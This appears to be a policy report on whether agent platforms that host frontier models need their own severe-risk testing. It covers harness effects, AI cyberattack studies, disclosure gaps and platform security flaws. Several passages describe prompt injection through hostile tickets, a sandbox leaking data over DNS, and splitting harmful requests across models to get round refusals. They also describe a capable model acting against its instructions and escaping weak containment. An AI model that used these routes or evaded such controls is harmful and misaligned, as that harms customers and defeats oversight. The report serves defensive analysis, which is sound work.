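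Such a law would need a trigger other than training compute, because adding a tool to a platform uses none. The EU's code already has such a trigger for a company's own models, in its provisions on additional tools and new integrations. Legislators could extend it to companies that host models, so that adding a major tool to a platform that offers a systemic-risk model would require a new assessment, even if another company trained the model.

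## Which risks does model-by-model assessment leave untested?

When companies test models one at a time, they learn little about how much a particular platform's harness, memory and tools add to a model's dangerous abilities, and nothing about how a customer's finished agent behaves with its real permissions. The evidence that platforms add to severe risks is indirect and is strongest for cyberattacks. There is direct evidence on permissions, because researchers have found serious weaknesses in all three companies' agent products. The known cases exposed data and accounts but did not threaten mass harm.

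### The case for leaving platforms out

A harness can give a model access to a command line, but the model has to know which commands to use. If the abilities that could cause severe harm come from the model, it makes sense to test the model, and its maker is best placed to do that. Makers also already test models with tools. Amazon built a hacking agent around Nova 2.0 Lite, and Microsoft and Google both tell their testers to add scaffolding. A host that repeated such tests in its own harness might learn nothing new.

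The maker's safeguards usually come with the model too. AWS's model documentation, *Claude Fable 5*, advises Bedrock developers to build software that can handle refusals, which are much more common than with earlier Claude models.

A determined attacker may not need a managed platform. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, compares harnesses on a coding benchmark. With Claude Opus 4.5, a harness of roughly 100 lines of code scored 76.8%, and a far more elaborate one scored 77.6%. Someone who can get almost the same performance from a short, free program loses little if AWS or Google refuses to serve them.

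This reasoning works well for malicious customers but much less well for honest ones, such as the firm with the IT support agent. In that firm's case, the danger comes from an outsider's hostile ticket or the agent's mistake, and the platform's default settings affect how far the harm from either can spread. The point about safeguards also fails for open-weight models, because their developers can't enforce safeguards on a copy that another company hosts.

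### The case for including them

Microsoft has made one of the better arguments for testing platforms. In its September transparency report, it wrote that risk increasingly depends on how people combine models and tools, what permissions they grant, how memory changes an agent's behaviour and how actions build on one another, so it called governance based on evaluating individual models "less effective" for whole systems. Microsoft had already described model-level work as necessary but not sufficient in its February framework.

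Microsoft used this point to explain its spending on agent identity, monitoring and runtime controls, and did not conclude that it should test platforms for severe risks. Model tests can also be "less effective" and still have plenty of value. But the statement makes it hard for Microsoft to argue that a good model evaluation is enough to show that an agent is safe.

Some agents use more than one model, so there is no single model to evaluate. In *Inside Copilot Studio*, the security company Pluto Security examined the product's default settings and found that one agent could use Claude Sonnet 4.6 to plan, GPT-4.1 mini to handle a prompt and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to operate a computer, within one turn. Anthropic can test the two Claude models and OpenAI can test GPT-4.1 mini, but neither company chose the combination.

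The host can also see misuse that no model maker can. Suppose an attacker on Bedrock uses Claude to study a target's network, then uses an open-weight model for the steps Claude refuses. Anthropic's safeguards apply only to the steps done with Claude, and the open-weight model's maker receives no traffic, so only AWS could connect the two parts of the attack.

### How much a harness adds on ordinary tasks

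The two cases differ mainly over how much a harness changes what a model can do. Published measurements of this effect vary widely, partly because the researchers used different tasks.

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models through three harnesses on 139 general-assistant questions that call for web research, file reading and multi-step reasoning. On the harder questions, changing the harness moved Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points, but GPT-5.5's by only 6. Within the Claude family, the strongest model gained the most from a change of harness on those questions, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their harness.

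The 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures halves it. The simplest harness also had somewhat different tools from the other two, so the gap doesn't come only from how each harness organised the work. This difference in tools weakens the experiment as a test of control loops, but it matters less for judging a platform, which supplies both the loop and the tools.

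Tests on software work show much smaller effects. METR's *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's general-purpose harnesses with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's harness in 50.7% of statistical resamples, close to the 50% expected if the two performed equally. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's harness in 14.5%. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports differences of 0 to 8 points in pass rates between harnesses running the same model, although some harnesses used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as others.

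Adding agents can greatly improve performance or harm it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams across 260 configurations, keeping the tools and computing budget equal. Teams with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, while teams of independent agents did 70% worse on step-by-step planning. Extra agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Anthropic has reported a 90.2% gain on its internal research evaluation, according to *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026). That evaluation suited teams because the work split easily into parallel searches.

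These results conflict less than they seem to. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how consistently the same models do best under different harnesses. Agreement between harnesses was 0.852 on one demanding benchmark but only 0.151 on a web-browsing benchmark, though the second estimate is very uncertain. A host therefore can't assume that a harness that adds little to a model's coding performance will add little to its browsing performance, or to an attack that uses a browser.

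Platforms sell some of the harness components that improve performance. *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues that measured the components of a harness separately. Long-term memory added 5.6 points, tools 3.3 and middleware (the code between the model and its tools) 2.2, while the system prompt alone reduced performance by 2.3. Foundry and AgentCore provide roughly the first three components, and the customer writes the system prompt.

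Harnesses may affect a model's safety less than its ability. Starace cites a controlled study of six frontier models in four deployment set-ups, which found only small effects on measured safety when the question format stayed the same. But *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) lists weapons and cyberattacks among the areas that still need this kind of test, and gives that work the highest priority. It also predicts that a harness could break a harmful request into fragments, so that a model refuses some and completes others. A Copilot Studio agent that sends different fragments to different models would be a good test case for this.

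### How much it adds to a cyberattack

Hacking is the severe risk with the most relevant evidence. RAND, a research organisation, ran a randomised trial for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges (*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Access to 2025 chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges.

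In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their prompts and stepped in only to deal with stalled processes.

The comparison shows how quickly the practical danger grew, but not why, because RAND changed three things at once. It replaced chatbots with an agent, used newer models, and removed the human participants, who may have used the chatbots badly. The harness was clearly necessary, since a chatbot can't run its own commands, but its share of the improvement is unknown.

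AISI has looked more closely at one thing a platform can provide, the ability to keep working on a task for longer. With the security company Irregular, it let models use far more tokens than evaluators normally allow. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, enough to cross a capability threshold.

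Newer models made better use of the extra budget, which is evidence that the ability comes from the model. But the agents also needed software that condensed their history so they could keep track of a long task, and AISI couldn't precisely separate the model's contribution from the software's. AISI's later post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that its standard tests understate what models can do because they use a simple harness and a low token limit.

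AISI also let agents use more computation on two simulated networks. A version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts, and an attack on an industrial control system in three of ten. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that performance across seven models improved steadily with more computation and did not plateau. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so these scores don't directly predict success against a real company.

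A model evaluation with a small budget or a weak harness can therefore miss a dangerous ability. This supports improving model evaluations as much as it supports testing platforms. None of these studies compared a model's performance on a dangerous task inside AgentCore, Copilot Studio, Foundry or Google's agent platform with the same model's performance in a simple harness.

### What agent platforms disclose

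Outsiders can learn very little about any such tests the hosts have done privately. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents and agent builders, up to 31 December 2025. It looked for eight kinds of safety information on each, including guardrails, evaluations and outside testing, and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. Enterprise products had the largest share of empty entries, 69 of 104, compared with 42 of 96 for chat products.

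Only four agents had their own system card, which is a published account of a system's tests and risks. They were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The company that made each agent also made its model, so it could test the two together, as Microsoft did with MDASH.

The AI Agent Index's *Copilot Agents* entry records no public information on guardrails or sandboxing for agents built in Copilot Studio. The testing it lists was for Microsoft 365 Copilot, a separate product. The index's *Gemini Enterprise* entry, which covers Google's workplace agent product, lists Model Armor as a guardrail but records no risk evaluation, safety results or outside testing. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* recommends safety tools, but a customer planning a severe attack could leave most of them off.

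The AI Agent Index (2025) includes no Amazon platform. It excludes products that require software engineering, which probably explains why Amazon's AgentCore and Microsoft's Foundry Agent Service are absent. An empty entry means only that Staufer and colleagues found nothing public. They gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, and only four companies offered substantive comments. Microsoft has since described its review of Foundry's memory feature and published cards for several platforms, so a new edition would probably give it a better score.

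Staufer and colleagues argue that documentation covering only the model can falsely reassure buyers and regulators. They describe an agent made on an enterprise builder as jointly produced by a platform provider, which can't foresee every use, and a customer, which can't inspect the model. In the IT support example, the firm would learn a lot about Claude from its system card, but nothing about the laptops.

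### Security failures in the platforms

Several of the reported failures came from default permissions that were too broad. *Double Agents*, by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined Vertex AI Agent Engine. A hijacked agent could reach sensitive customer data and Google's proprietary code, according to the OECD's *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions* (2026). Google updated its documentation and published advice on reducing the risk. XM Cyber, another security company, found that someone with minimal permissions could take over powerful accounts that Google manages for the same service. Google replied that the service was "working as intended".

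Unit 42 found a similar problem in Amazon's starter toolkit for AgentCore, which gave new agents broad privileges across a customer's AWS account instead of limiting them to the resources they needed. An attacker who hijacked one agent could do damage well beyond that agent's job.

AgentCore's code sandbox also failed to isolate the network completely. According to SC Media's *AWS Bedrock tool vulnerability allows data exfiltration via DNS leaks*, researchers at BeyondTrust found that sensitive data could leave an environment that customers had reason to think was closed. TechNadu's *AWS Bedrock Sandbox Vulnerability Allows DNS bypass, No Patch Available* reports that AWS did not patch the flaw and advised worried customers to use a different network mode. AWS did fix a separate flaw in how AgentCore's software development kit handled outside input (AWS (2026)).

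Other failures began when an agent or assistant processed material containing hostile instructions. The index lists one in Microsoft's Copilot and another in Gemini Enterprise, and both could have exposed private information.

All of these are ordinary security failures that could have happened with a weak or a strong model, and no test of weapons knowledge or hacking skill would have found them. Microsoft makes a related point about permissions in *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*, which says an agent can be "working as designed" and still do things a person would be unlikely to approve.

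Such failures could plausibly lead to severe harm in two ways. First, a bad default can affect thousands of customers at once, including hospitals and power companies. Second, if a highly capable model started acting against its instructions, permissions and sandboxes would be the main things stopping it, and a sandbox that leaks data to an outsider might also fail to contain the model. No reported case has caused severe harm in either way, but both possibilities give a host reason to consider platform security when it assesses severe risks, instead of leaving it entirely to the ordinary security team.

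### Microsoft's autonomy threshold applied to Claude Fable 5

AWS describes Claude Fable 5 as "capable of sustained autonomous operation across multi-day tasks". That resembles part of Microsoft's threshold for a high autonomy rating, which includes doing several days' worth of general human work and recovering from complex errors. Microsoft sells Fable 5 on Foundry, but its framework doesn't cover hosted models, so the framework doesn't require Microsoft to assess Fable 5 against that threshold.

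Fable 5 would probably move from the initial screening to the deeper assessment, where testers would give it whatever tools or team of agents brought out its full autonomy. If they rated it high, Microsoft would have to either add safeguards until a new evaluation put it at medium or below, or stop offering it.

The rating would be awkward to lower. Filters can lower a weapons rating by blocking dangerous answers, but a safeguard that stopped Fable 5 from working unattended for long periods would remove much of the reason customers buy it.

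Microsoft's framework lets assessors consider safeguards in the surrounding system. For Foundry, these could include a limit on how long an agent runs, narrow permissions and human approval for irreversible actions. To rely on them, Microsoft would have to examine the platform as well as the model, checking that the safeguards worked and that customers couldn't turn them off.

The comparison doesn't show that Fable 5 would receive a high rating. AWS's phrase is a product description that gives no success rate or range of tasks. Microsoft measures tasks by the time a human expert would need, but AWS may mean the agent's running time, and an agent might spend three days on something a person could do in an afternoon. AISI also uses human expert time, but its longest cyber task takes 12 hours, so even a perfect score would not demonstrate several days of work.

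A high rating would require Microsoft to find out whether Fable 5 was safe to host, but it would not prove that the model was unsafe. Anthropic has tested the model extensively, and much of Microsoft's work might repeat those tests. The new information would come from running the model with Foundry's own memory, tools and controls.

### Remedies and what they would cost

A host could test the leading models it lists, set thresholds for its platform, share testing with model makers, or monitor use across customers. The table applies each remedy to two cases: a new Foundry tool that makes Claude much better at hacking, and a hostile ticket sent to the IT support agent.

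| Remedy | The new hacking tool | The hostile ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Host checks each leading model before listing it | Misses the tool if it arrives after the check | Doesn't test it |
| Host sets a threshold for platform changes | Can stop the tool before release | Can test default controls, but not the firm's permissions |
| Host and model maker test together | Can measure the danger with Claude's safeguards on and off | Can show how easily a hidden instruction misleads Claude on that platform |
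| Host monitors use across customers | Finds misuse after it starts | May notice the same attack on several firms |

Checking listed models would be affordable if the host tested only the few near the frontier. AISI's long cyber runs cost about $10 each on average, and all cost less than $60. Running each of 100 tasks five times in a simple harness and five times in the host's own would take 1,000 runs, or about $10,000 per model at AISI's average. Newer models may cost more, and the host would also have to pay people to build the tests and read the transcripts, but the total would still be small for companies of this size.

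Realistic tests would cost more. Sperisen and colleagues warn that simple hacking challenges are close to useless for measuring the best agents, and that evaluators now need to test them on networks with active defenders. Amazon's weapons trial, with nearly 800 participants, suggests that human studies are also expensive. To limit costs, a host could begin by testing for cyberattack risks and leave most weapons testing to the model's maker.

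A threshold for the platform would deal with the timing problem. Before releasing a major tool, the host would test its most capable models with and without it, and hold the tool back if any combination crossed a set level of danger. That level should be absolute rather than a relative increase, because a tool that doubles the success rate from 1% to 2% adds little threat, while a rise from 45% to 60% could matter a great deal.

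There are too many combinations to test them all. Ten optional tools allow 1,024 different sets, before anyone changes the model or the memory settings. Kim and colleagues found that teams of agents tend to lose efficiency on tasks with many tools, so turning everything on wouldn't necessarily produce the most dangerous agent. Testers would have to choose a few set-ups that a competent attacker might use, and accept that they will miss some. Publishing the results in a system card for the platform, as Staufer and colleagues recommend for agents, would let others look for set-ups they missed.

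Shared testing would let Anthropic and a host company test Claude without its safeguards, using the host's unreleased tools. The obstacles are mostly commercial. Google competes with Anthropic, so Anthropic may not want to hand over that version of the model, and Google may not want Anthropic to see its next agent service. An outside tester such as AISI or METR could have access to both under confidentiality terms. This would slow some launches, particularly if three hosts wanted tests in the same week.

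Monitoring across customers would cover agents that nobody anticipated in advance tests. Its main drawback is the risk to privacy, which caused the dispute over Fable 5's data in June. A host could reduce that risk by monitoring actions instead of conversations. Microsoft already gives its customers tools that record what an agent does and when it breaks a rule. With similar records from many customers, a host could notice, without reading any support tickets, that forty unrelated support agents had suddenly started running the same script. The host would sometimes mistake a routine software update for an attack, and it would notice a real attack only after the first few firms had been affected.
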